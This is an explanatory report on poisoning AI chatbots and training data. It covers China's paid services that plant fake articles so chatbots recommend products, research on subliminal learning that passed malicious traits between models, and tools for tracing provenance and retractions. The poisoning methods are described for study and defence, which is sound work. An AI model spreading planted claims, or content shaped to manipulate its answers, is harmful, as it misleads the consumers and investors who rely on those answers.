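On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed on its annual consumer rights programme that people were selling this kind of manipulation as a service. An industry insider working with CCTV reporters invented a fitness wristband called the Apollo 9. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that the wristband's advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors". The insider used software bought openly online to produce more than ten fake articles, some with invented customers and experts.

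China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that the insider needed only hours to create the product and spread the reviews, and that a popular chatbot was soon recommending it. Caixin Global says two models ranked it highly within days. Cheng's China Daily report, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026), confirms the main findings and describes the target as the information that AI "retrieves when answering user queries". The speed of the effect suggests retrieval here too. Some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, but most chatbots later identified the product as fake.

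Real customers pay for longer campaigns. The Star describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package and appeared at the top of several AI assistants' recommendations during that time. The service provider posted AI-written articles from thousands of accounts. Retrieval is enough to explain the result, although six months is also long enough for some of the articles to have reached a model's training data.

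Some services target investors. A GEO executive told Caixin Global that listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO providers meet before earnings announcements to plan the answers AI will give people. The providers charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask AI will see the company's preferred version. Nobody has published an independent measurement of whether providers meet this guarantee. Answers about newly announced earnings would have to come mainly from retrieval.

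The size of the trade is also uncertain. One research firm valued China's GEO market at almost 35 billion yuan in 2025, while TechRepublic's *How a Fake Fitness Tracker Became an AI ‘Top Pick’* cites an estimate of 250 million. The estimates differ by a factor of 140, so they probably measure different things, and neither separates honest marketing from deception.

In June, after CCTV's exposure, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that providers were still selling the service under milder descriptions such as "source management". To show customers that it works, providers ask a chatbot about the brand before and after the campaign. This is weak proof, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. The legal scholars Chen and Zhu (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, recommend repeated tests over time, combined with records of what the provider published and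 when.

### How to tell retrieval from training

Comparing a model's answers before and after a claim appears cannot show whether the weights changed if search is on. A tester can check this by turning search off and comparing two versions of the model, one with a training cutoff before the claim appeared and one with a cutoff after it, as in the test for r/poisonai's jokes. Asking the newer version again with search on then separates the effect of search from the effect of training.

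The change in the rate of false answers from the older version to the newer version with search off estimates the effect of training. The further change when search is turned on estimates the effect of retrieval. If the three rates are 4%, 5% and 30%, retrieval accounts for 25 of the 26 percentage points of increase.

| Older version, search off | Newer version, search off | Newer version, search on | Likely explanation |
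|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | Retrieval |
| Low | High | High | Training, perhaps with retrieval as well |
| Low | High | Low | Training, with search correcting the error |
| High | High | High | Guessing, or the wording of the question |

The older version matters because a model can repeat a claim it has never encountered. NewsGuard's question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" falsely implies that the Ukrainian president banned Trump's social network. A model that knows nothing about the subject might invent a reason.

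The newer version may also be more or less willing to accept false assumptions in general. To allow for this, the tester can add similar false claims that nobody has published. If the rates for those claims are a₀ and b₀, a better estimate of the training effect is

(b − a) − (b₀ − a₀).

Detecting small effects requires many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 430 independent answers from each version. Asking 13 questions 33 times each would not be equivalent, because answers to the same question tend to agree.

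Pęzik and colleagues found that a model's knowledge can end well before its declared training cutoff, so the tester should first check that the newer version knows about ordinary events from the weeks after the claim appeared. The tester must also be sure that search is off, most simply by running an open-weight model on a computer without an internet connection.

Neither 2025 audit of Pravda's influence included this comparison. The February 2025 story about the burning effigy would now be a poor test, because a newer model has probably also trained on articles debunking it. An obscure Pravda claim that no fact-checker has covered would be better, if the researchers do not publish their list of claims before the newer model's training data is collected.

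## How can a developer know where data came from and whether to trust it?

A developer can usually tell where it collected a page and whether its stored copy has changed since. It is harder to find out who first made the claims on the page, and no record can prove that those claims are true. A developer therefore needs to check three things separately: origin (who published the text), integrity (whether the copy is unchanged) and reliability (whether the text is likely to be true). Three stored texts about Aldmere's tap water illustrate this.

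| Stored text | Did the news site publish it? | Is it unchanged? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false report, saved at noon | Yes | Yes | No |
| The correction, after a program cut its last paragraph | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stranger's forum post that the water is safe, saved in full | No | Yes | Yes |

The false report passes both the origin and integrity checks, because the site did publish it and the stored file matches what the site sent. A developer who kept only texts that passed both checks would keep the one false statement and discard the two true ones.

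### What a useful record holds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes lineage, the record of what happened to a piece of data, from provenance, which also covers who created it and with what authority and rights. For a live data pipeline, the record should also show who could have altered the page. The record for the Aldmere report might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it is useful for |
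|---|---|---|
| Address | The article's page on the news site | Fetching the page again to look for a correction |
| Time | Published 09:00, collected 12:00, 11 August 2026 | Telling whether the copy is older than the correction |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the page as collected | Detecting changes to the stored copy |
| Publisher | The company that owned the site that day | Noticing a later sale |
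| Who may edit | Staff; visitors may add comments | Separating the article from strangers' text |
| Licence | All rights reserved | Deciding whether training is lawful |
| Processing history | Menus removed, filters passed, training runs | Finding the models that learned from it |

One hash is not enough, because removing the menus changes the text and therefore its hash. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends recording hashes or digital signatures at several points in the data supply chain. An engineer can then find the step at which a text changed. A signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file, so it helps establish origin as well as integrity.

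*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a lower minimum of one record for each part of a training corpus. The record covers the source, collection method, licence, filtering and deduplication policies, and the dataset versions that entered training. A developer with this record would know that a model had trained on Common Crawl's August snapshot, but would need a record for each document to know whether the Aldmere page had survived the filters.

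Filling in provenance records is harder than storing them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. At 500 bytes each, records for these documents would take up 1.6 terabytes, less than a tenth of the roughly 18 terabytes of text. But a crawler receives a page without a list of the people who can edit it, and the site's owner may not be the company named at the bottom of the page.

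### Copies, translations and summaries

A provenance record describes one copy of a text, and the link to the original is often lost when somebody reuses it. The copy of the Aldmere report republished at 11:00 has its own address, publisher and hash, and its record contains no link to the original unless the republishing site credits it. Deduplication can show that the two pages are nearly identical, but collection times don't prove which was published first, because a crawler may reach the copy before the original.

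Translation removes even the shared wording. A developer can look for translations with a program that compares meaning, but the program may also match articles that two reporters wrote independently about the same event. Summaries are also hard to trace because they can combine several sources. If a summary of ten articles contains one false sentence, a list of all ten does not show which article the sentence came from, or whether the summary's writer introduced it. Summarizing had removed the absurd details from the rabies joke that reached DuckDuckGo, along with its connection to a satirical forum.

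A developer that translates or rewrites pages with its own software can keep track of where the new text came from by attaching the original page's provenance record to it, but it cannot do this for text that strangers rewrote before the crawler collected it.

### Traits that pass through generated data

Text that a model generates from scratch has no source page. Its record should name the model and version that produced it, because a 2025 finding shows that reading the text may not reveal what a model will learn from it.

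In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training. The researchers also ran the experiment with a first model that earlier training had made malicious. They filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the second model still gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions.

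The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, or from closely matched ones, and generally failed between unrelated models. The number lists therefore did not carry a hidden message that any reader could decode. A simplified calculation shows why the shared start matters. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is proportional to the learning rate. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

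Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on lists of numbers moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst leaves them no closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for a single small step. Real training takes many steps, so the proof does not guarantee that a trait will transfer, but the experiments show that it can.

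A content filter would have let these number lists through, but a record of which model generated them would at least have shown that they came from a model with a known fault. Such a record would not help a developer who did not know about the fault. Developers also lack such a record for chatbot text that strangers have posted on the web, although that text is less likely to come from a model with the same starting weights as the model being trained.

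### How good are existing records?

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and legal experts, traced 1,858 widely used fine-tuning datasets, in 44 collections, back to their sources, creators and licences (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). The group looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, since a licence in the same folder may cover only the accompanying code.

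More than 70% of the licences on the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face were listed as "unspecified", a share the auditors reduced to 30% by tracing the datasets. They also compared the licences shown on Hugging Face with those the original authors had chosen. In 66% of the cases they analysed, the two belonged to different categories of use, and Hugging Face's label was often more permissive.

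These errors matter for security because they show how records deteriorate. People combine, repackage and re-upload datasets, and each new uploader can drop or change a label. Licence records contain errors even though developers have a legal reason to get them right, so records of who could edit a page are unlikely to be any better, though the audit did not examine them.

The audit's records were too coarse to show when someone copied a page. Mahari and colleagues used the date the dataset's creators published their work as the time of collection. If a dataset came out in December, that date would not show whether its creators had copied the Aldmere article before or after the correction. The initiative has since extended its audits to speech and video, but a dataset-level audit can't replace the records a crawler makes as it fetches each page.

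### From an answer back to the training text

When a model makes a false statement, a developer may want to find the training text that led to it. The most direct method is to search the training data for the same words. OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models.

The tool first finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. An index of the data in alphabetical order makes this quick, much as a dictionary lets a reader find a word without reading every page. Many matches are common phrases, so OLMoTrace scores each passage by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the data:

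score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Long passages and rare words produce low scores. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in a test of 98 conversations, the tool keeps the 23 passages with the lowest scores. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. In the test, the search took an average of 4.5 seconds.

If an OLMo model repeated the claim about Aldmere in the article's own words, OLMoTrace could find the stored report. A developer could then open the live page and see the correction. But a match does not show that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as evidence for what the model wrote. A language model acting as judge gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance score of only 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

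Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because the changed names broke these passages into short fragments that many programs share.

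Other tools compare meaning instead of exact words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that converts an answer into a list of numbers and retrieves the training passages with the most similar lists. It can find a paraphrase, but its developers call it a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". It would help little with subliminal learning, where the training data can be number sequences that don't resemble a statement about owls.

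Influence functions address the causal question of how an answer would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. Retraining for every example would be far too expensive, so the method estimates the result from gradients, which describe how a small change in each weight affects the model's error. For a training example z and an answer a, the estimated increase in the model's error on a after removing z is

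(1/N) · ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here N is the number of training examples, ∇L(a) and ∇L(z) are the gradients for the answer and the example, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A large positive result means the example helped produce the answer. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries, and researchers have to approximate it.

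*Under the Influence* (2026) tested these approximations on pretraining data. The examples they identified were relevant on average but did not always contain the property the researchers were looking for. An example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the answer. Results also varied with model size, the property and the approximation.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) estimate which training texts influenced a model's answer. They adjust the model to make the answer more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then measure which training texts the model predicts better or worse as a result. The method outperformed earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call the question of which data most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem".

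All these methods need access to the training data, and those based on gradients also need the weights. A developer can use the methods to shortlist suspect documents, then train a small model with and without those documents to test whether they affect its behavior. Outsiders investigating a commercial model have to start with whatever its developer discloses.

### What developers disclose in Europe

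Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the names of large public datasets, the periods of crawling, and whether the company used data from its users. Companies must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content crawled, though small companies can give a shorter list. They must state when they last collected data and whether the model continues to be trained on new data after that date.

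These rules mainly serve copyright holders and people whose personal data a company may have used, so they leave out much that a security researcher would want to know. Companies do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they may exclude constantly changing datasets from their size estimates. Material that a model only retrieves while answering is also exempt, unless the model learns from it. The rules would therefore not have covered the false answers about Trump's death and the hot dog contest.

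The summaries for two recent models show how companies interpret the requirements. The Grok column draws on the *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from SpacexAI (formerly xAI), which also covers Grok 4.6, a version with further post-training. The other column draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| | Grok 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
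| Entered the EU market | 12 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Period of crawling | January 2024 to June 2026 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Latest data | June 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Large public datasets named | None | Common Crawl |
| Websites named as crawled sources | X | None |
| User data | Conversations with Grok, Cursor workflow data | Use of products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Models named as sources of generated data | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |
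| Training after the latest date | "continuously refined on new data" | Not stated |

Training data can be just weeks old when a model is released. Some of GPT-6 Astra's training data was four weeks old at release, although the crawling had ended in May. For Grok 4.6, crawling ended roughly six to ten weeks before release (SpacexAI gives only the month). Grok's sources include posts on X, where anyone with an account can publish.

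SpacexAI discloses that it continues to refine the model on new data, but it does not state which sources it uses, how often it changes the weights or how long it spends checking the data. It mentions "anonymized Cursor workflow data" without explaining whether that includes programmers' reactions to suggestions. Coordinated users could influence those reactions.

OpenAI's answers about user data are easy to misunderstand. OpenAI answers "No" to the question about interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself and "Yes" to the one about its other products. The "No" may mean only that nobody outside the company had used the model before its release. People who used ChatGPT with an earlier model may still have contributed to the training data.

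The crawling period is also puzzling because it includes 2013, and OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Pages collected in 2013 must have come from someone else's crawl, unless the date refers to something other than collection. The company names Common Crawl but not the snapshots it used, so outsiders cannot search the same archives to check whether a particular page was in its starting material.

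The generated data could transmit traits through subliminal learning. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which makes transfer from GPT-5.6 less likely if the two models started from different weights. Neither company discloses enough about its models' starting weights for an outsider to judge the risk.

### How useful are the summaries?

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, publishes its assessments of the summaries in a public list called *GPAI Training Transparency*. As of the last update, the lab had found 80 summaries, graded 64 of them and was still evaluating the other 16. It believed another 46 models should have had a summary but did not. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Grok 4.5 received C for both. The list had no separate grade for Grok 4.6.

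The best grades went mostly to smaller developers with open models. The French company Pleias received A+ in both categories for one summary, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus received A and A+. Detailed disclosure is therefore possible, though it is easier for developers that already publish their data and have less to lose from a copyright claim.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes how evaluators score up to 242 items as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving important items more weight. They count optional information as if it were required, so a low grade does not by itself mean a company broke the law. The grades measure how well a company documents its data, and a well-documented dataset can still contain planted pages.

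Copyright holders and security reviewers can have different priorities. In its assessment of an earlier OpenAI model, *GPT-5.5* (2026), the lab rated the lack of a proper list of domains as a serious fault and the failure to state whether training continued after the latest collection date as a minor one. For someone assessing a live data pipeline, the second omission is at least as important as the first.

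By 7 August 2026, the lab had found 39 summaries, and it reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no company had identified the specific websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which version. A complete list of websites might help attackers choose where to plant text, but they can already guess that developers crawl Reddit, Wikipedia and large news sites. Even a list that met the requirement might omit a site as small as Aldmere's. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer rightsholders' enquiries about unlisted domains.

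The law has still made some companies more open. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models noted in an earlier *xAI Transparency Report* that xAI did not disclose its crawler's name. The company now discloses the name, when it crawled, and a general description of the sources.

Further pressure may follow, since the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

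Even with better enforcement, the summaries would lag behind a live pipeline. A company that continues training must update its summary every six months, or sooner if new data changes the content significantly. A model that received new weights every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, could go through about 870 versions in that time. The public can learn from the summary that such a pipeline exists, but the developer needs its own records to find out what entered it on a given day.

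### Ratings and reputations

Once a developer knows who published a page, they can use the publisher's past behaviour to estimate whether the page is true. The simplest method is to have someone assess each site and give it a fixed score. The pipeline can look up this score instantly, which suits fresh data, but the score describes the site as a whole. A newspaper with excellent political coverage may publish poor health advice, and a good local paper can still make a mistake about the tap water.

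A reputation that changes with experience is more flexible. If a developer has checked n reports from a site and found s of them accurate, a simple estimate of its accuracy is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The added numbers stop a site with one accurate report from receiving a perfect score. A site with 98 accurate reports out of 100 scores 97%. If the owner sells the site and the buyer publishes ten false reports, the score falls only to 88%, because most of the reports on record predate the sale. If the developer starts a new record at the sale, the score after those ten reports is 8%.

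A change of ownership should at least reduce the weight of a site's earlier record. The same applies when somebody buys an expired domain, because the new owner gets the address but not the staff. Discarding the record entirely can be unfair to an honest buyer who keeps the same editors. Ownership records are also often out of date, so a developer who cannot learn of a sale could give recent reports more weight. If the last ten reports before a sale were accurate and the ten since were not, counting only the latest 20 would give a score of 50%. This method reacts faster than counting the full record, but it makes honest sites' scores less stable.

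Reputation also depends on somebody checking the reports. It would be better to penalise false reports, whoever exposes them, and give credit for prompt corrections than to mark sites down for each correction. Corrections are easy to find, but counting them penalises honest editors. The Aldmere site, which corrected its mistake within six hours, would lose points, while a site that never corrects anything would keep a perfect record.

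An attacker can exploit even a careful reputation system by publishing accurate news for a year before planting one false story. The site's high score would then help the false story pass. Reputation scores work best against attackers who need many sites quickly, because each new site has to build its own record of accuracy.

### Five reports that copy one agency

Agreement between sources can reveal errors that a site's reputation cannot, but only if the sources obtained their information independently. Suppose that a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Aldmere's water is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a news outlet investigating the matter would report unsafe water 80% of the time if the water was unsafe and 20% of the time if it was safe. Each such report is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by four:

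new odds = (1/9) × 4ᵏ,

where k is the number of *independent* reports. Five outlets that each investigate for themselves give odds of 1,024 to 9, or a probability of 99.1%.

If one news agency investigates and five newspapers print its report without checking it, k is 1. The odds that the report is true are then 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The newspapers would have printed the same words whether the agency was right or wrong, so their copies add no evidence. A program that counts the copies as five independent confirmations would be almost certain of a claim that is more likely false than true.

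Newspapers sometimes check a story a little before they reprint it. Suppose each of the five always prints a true report and has an independent 10% chance of catching a false one and dropping it. Each printed copy multiplies the odds that the report is true by 1/0.9. Together with the agency's own report, the five copies raise the probability to about 43%, still far below 99.1%.

A single good source can provide stronger evidence than several ordinary ones. If a water regulator issues a warning 80% of the time when water is unsafe but only 1% of the time when it is safe, a warning multiplies the odds that the water is unsafe by 80. This is more than three independent newspapers would contribute, and it raises the probability that the water is unsafe from about 10% to 90%.

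Developers need to find out which reports are independent. They can group articles that credit the same agency, share long passages or belong to the same owner. A shared unusual mistake is a particularly good clue, because two reporters are unlikely to misspell the water company's name the same way by chance. Translation and rewriting remove many of these clues. When it is unclear where several reports came from, it is safer to count them as one source until there is evidence that somebody checked the claim separately.

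Requiring sources to agree can also exclude true stories. An exclusive begins with only one source, and a small town may have only one newspaper. Lack of confirmation is a reason to be less certain about such a story, but it is not evidence that the story is false.

### Who gets left off the list?

A developer short of time may prefer an allowlist, which admits only approved sites. Critics object that this favours large, English-language publishers, which are the easiest to identify and assess. This is a serious objection, because a rating company has more customers for a score of an American newspaper than for a score of a local Telugu-language site. A reputation system also has more reports to check for a site that publishes a hundred articles a day.

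Accepting only data with a clear commercial licence is another reasonable rule that can have the same effect. In the Data Provenance Initiative's audit, Mahari and colleagues found that datasets closed to commercial use contained much of the material in less widely represented languages, as well as the more varied and creative tasks. A company following this rule would therefore lose a disproportionate amount of this material, even if it had no preference for English.

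Leaving out small publishers can also make a model easier to mislead. If the Aldmere site is not on the list, the model may never see its correction but still see a large newspaper's copy of the original mistake. In a language with only two approved news sites, an attacker who takes over one controls half of the approved news sources. A long list of modest, independent sites can be safer than a short list of prestigious ones.

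But admitting every site on equal terms would favour whoever can create the most sites. The Pravda network publishes in many languages, and small languages have fewer genuine articles to compete with its pages. Speakers of those languages would suffer both from a list that excluded their newspapers and from a pipeline that could not tell those newspapers from imitations.

The objection is strongest when an allowlist is the only way into a dataset. A developer could instead use the list to decide which pages to accept immediately, and hold the rest until someone has checked them or a correction has had time to appear. Small publishers would still face a delay, so the developer should pay people who know the language and region to assess local sites, and let publishers appeal. This costs more per page than rating large English-language sites, but a company that doesn't budget for it will reproduce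 the bias even with a well-designed list.

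## What happens when a source is retracted after a model has learned from it?

A model usually keeps what it learned from a source after the publisher withdraws that source. In a 2026 test without web search, three models recognised only 12% to 18% of well-known retracted papers. A search system can check a paper's status before using it, but the free tools researchers tested in 2025 did not do so reliably. Removing a paper's influence from a model's weights requires retraining or an approximate method that may only hide what the model learned.

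### Retraction, correction, silent edit and deletion

Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, says in its *Article Correction, Retraction and Removal Policy* that published articles should stay "extant, exact and unaltered as far as is possible". A retracted paper therefore normally stays online with a label. A correction changes or disowns part of a text and explains the change. A silent edit changes the text without explanation, and a deletion removes the page.

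| Action | What happens to the page | What a crawler can notice when it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | The text stays, with a label or a link to a notice | The label, if text extraction keeps it |
| Correction | The text changes and a note explains why, or a separate notice appears | The note, or a difference from the stored copy |
| Silent edit | The text changes without a note | Only a difference from the stored copy |
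| Deletion | The page disappears | That the page is gone, but not why |

Silent edits happen even in scientific journals. *Deputy department chair loses paper for image duplication, more retractions to follow*, from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research, includes a report that an Elsevier journal kept a heavily plagiarised paper online and let its authors make undisclosed changes that masked the copying. A crawler that had stored the first version could detect the changes, but not that they were made because of plagiarism.

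A missing page does not prove that its contents were false. According to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a New Zealand journal deleted a paper because of potential harm to Māori, months after publishing it. A crawler would not be able to distinguish this from a deletion for fraud or a website that had closed.

### Why the notice does not reach the model

Like the correction at Aldmere, a retraction notice does not change saved snapshots or trained weights. Even a crawl made after the retraction can collect the paper without the notice, because the notice is often a separate document with its own address and identifier.

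Other documents also keep repeating a retracted paper's claims. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) counted 94 citations of a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink that its journal retracted in April 2017. Nineteen of them came after the retraction. A developer who removed the paper, or trained only on text written after April 2017, could still include those 19 documents.

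### How long does it take?

Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. On average, 33 months passed between publication and retraction, with an average of 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because recent papers that journals would take ten years to retract could not yet be in the sample.

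The time from publication to retraction varies widely between cases. A Wiley journal retracted a paper on skin pigmentation at its authors' request 89 days after putting it online, according to the retraction notice, *RETRACTION* (2026). *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism.

These times are far longer than any workable delay in a live data pipeline. If retractions came at a constant rate, an average of 33 months after publication, a developer who waited a year before adding each paper would still take in 69% of the papers that journals eventually retract.

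For news, the larger problem may be that most errors are never corrected. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Maier asked people who had been sources for articles in ten American newspapers to check those articles for accuracy. They reported factual errors in 1,220 articles, and the newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of these. Many of the errors were probably minor, and editors might have disputed some. But if serious errors are corrected just as rarely, relying on publishers' corrections would miss almost all of them.

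Outside fact-checkers can respond to a false claim faster than its source retracts it. *Hoaxy* (2016), by Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, found that people on Twitter typically shared fact-checks 10 to 20 hours after the misinformation. That is soon enough to help a pipeline that waits a few days before ingesting new content.

### Do chatbots recognise retracted papers?

In 2025, researchers led by Mike Thelwall asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. Of these papers, 173 had been retracted, and the other 44 had raised concerns but had not been retracted. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received relatively high scores, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*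 explains that the team deliberately did not ask about retractions because an ordinary user would not. Failing to mention a retraction was an error only for the 173 retracted papers.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS-120B recognised 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). All three models failed to recognise 125 of the papers.

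The wording of the question may have lowered these figures. Thelwall gave the models each paper's title and abstract, and they often replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction, so they may have been searching the text instead of recalling what they had learned. Three retracted papers had accidentally entered the comparison set with "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models identified these as retracted in eight of nine cases when given the full text.

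False alarms were rare. Given only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly described papers as retracted in 28 of 48,831 answers, or 0.06%. But retracted papers are rare too. If one paper in 1,000 is retracted, and the models recognise 15% of those, the chance that a paper they call retracted really is retracted is

(0.001 × 0.15)/(0.001 × 0.15 + 0.999 × 0.0006) ≈ 20%.

The models also generated detailed but fake retraction notices for some of these false alarms. A developer should therefore not remove a paper just because a model labels it as retracted.

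Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools, including some that search for papers, as they were available to the public between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked the tools two general questions about its subject, requested a summary, and then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

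| Tool | All five answers correct, out of 15 papers | Retracted paper in a topic overview without a warning, out of 15 | Repeated questions whose score changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
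| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

The last three tools in the table, all specialised research assistants, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on databases that their operators do not regularly update with new retractions. If so, searching those databases offers little protection against retracted papers.

The scores are only a rough guide. A tool could pass the general questions by failing to find the retracted paper. The researchers also asked about retraction status only for retracted papers, so a tool that always answered "yes" would have passed that question. Neither this test nor Thelwall's compared the same model with search on and off, so the benefit of search remains unclear.

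Konradin Metze and colleagues tested whether 21 chatbots could identify retracted papers. Their list of 132 publications contained 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different results for the same prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

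In another 2025 test, GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues describe the same study as finding unflagged retracted work in over 70% of prompts. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so neither figure is a safe basis for comparison.

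The problem still occurred in October 2026, when McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended the Wansink paper as the most relevant study without mentioning that it had been retracted nine years earlier. This is a single answer, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### A microscope technique that does not exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense term that sounds like a laboratory method. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to scans of two papers from the 1950s, where the scanning software had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar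 listed 22 papers containing it.

Snoswell and colleagues had language models complete passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. Their test shows that the models had learned the faulty text, but it does not show that they would recommend the method to a chemist.

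Publishers handled the phrase inconsistently. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a chemist flagged a paper containing it in November 2022 and that Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024. MDPI corrected the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier first defended the wording in one of its papers as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, and later issued a correction.

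None of these actions changed the faulty scans. A developer could exclude every page that contains the phrase, but this would also exclude the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense.

### A disease that does not exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers not yet peer-reviewed. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

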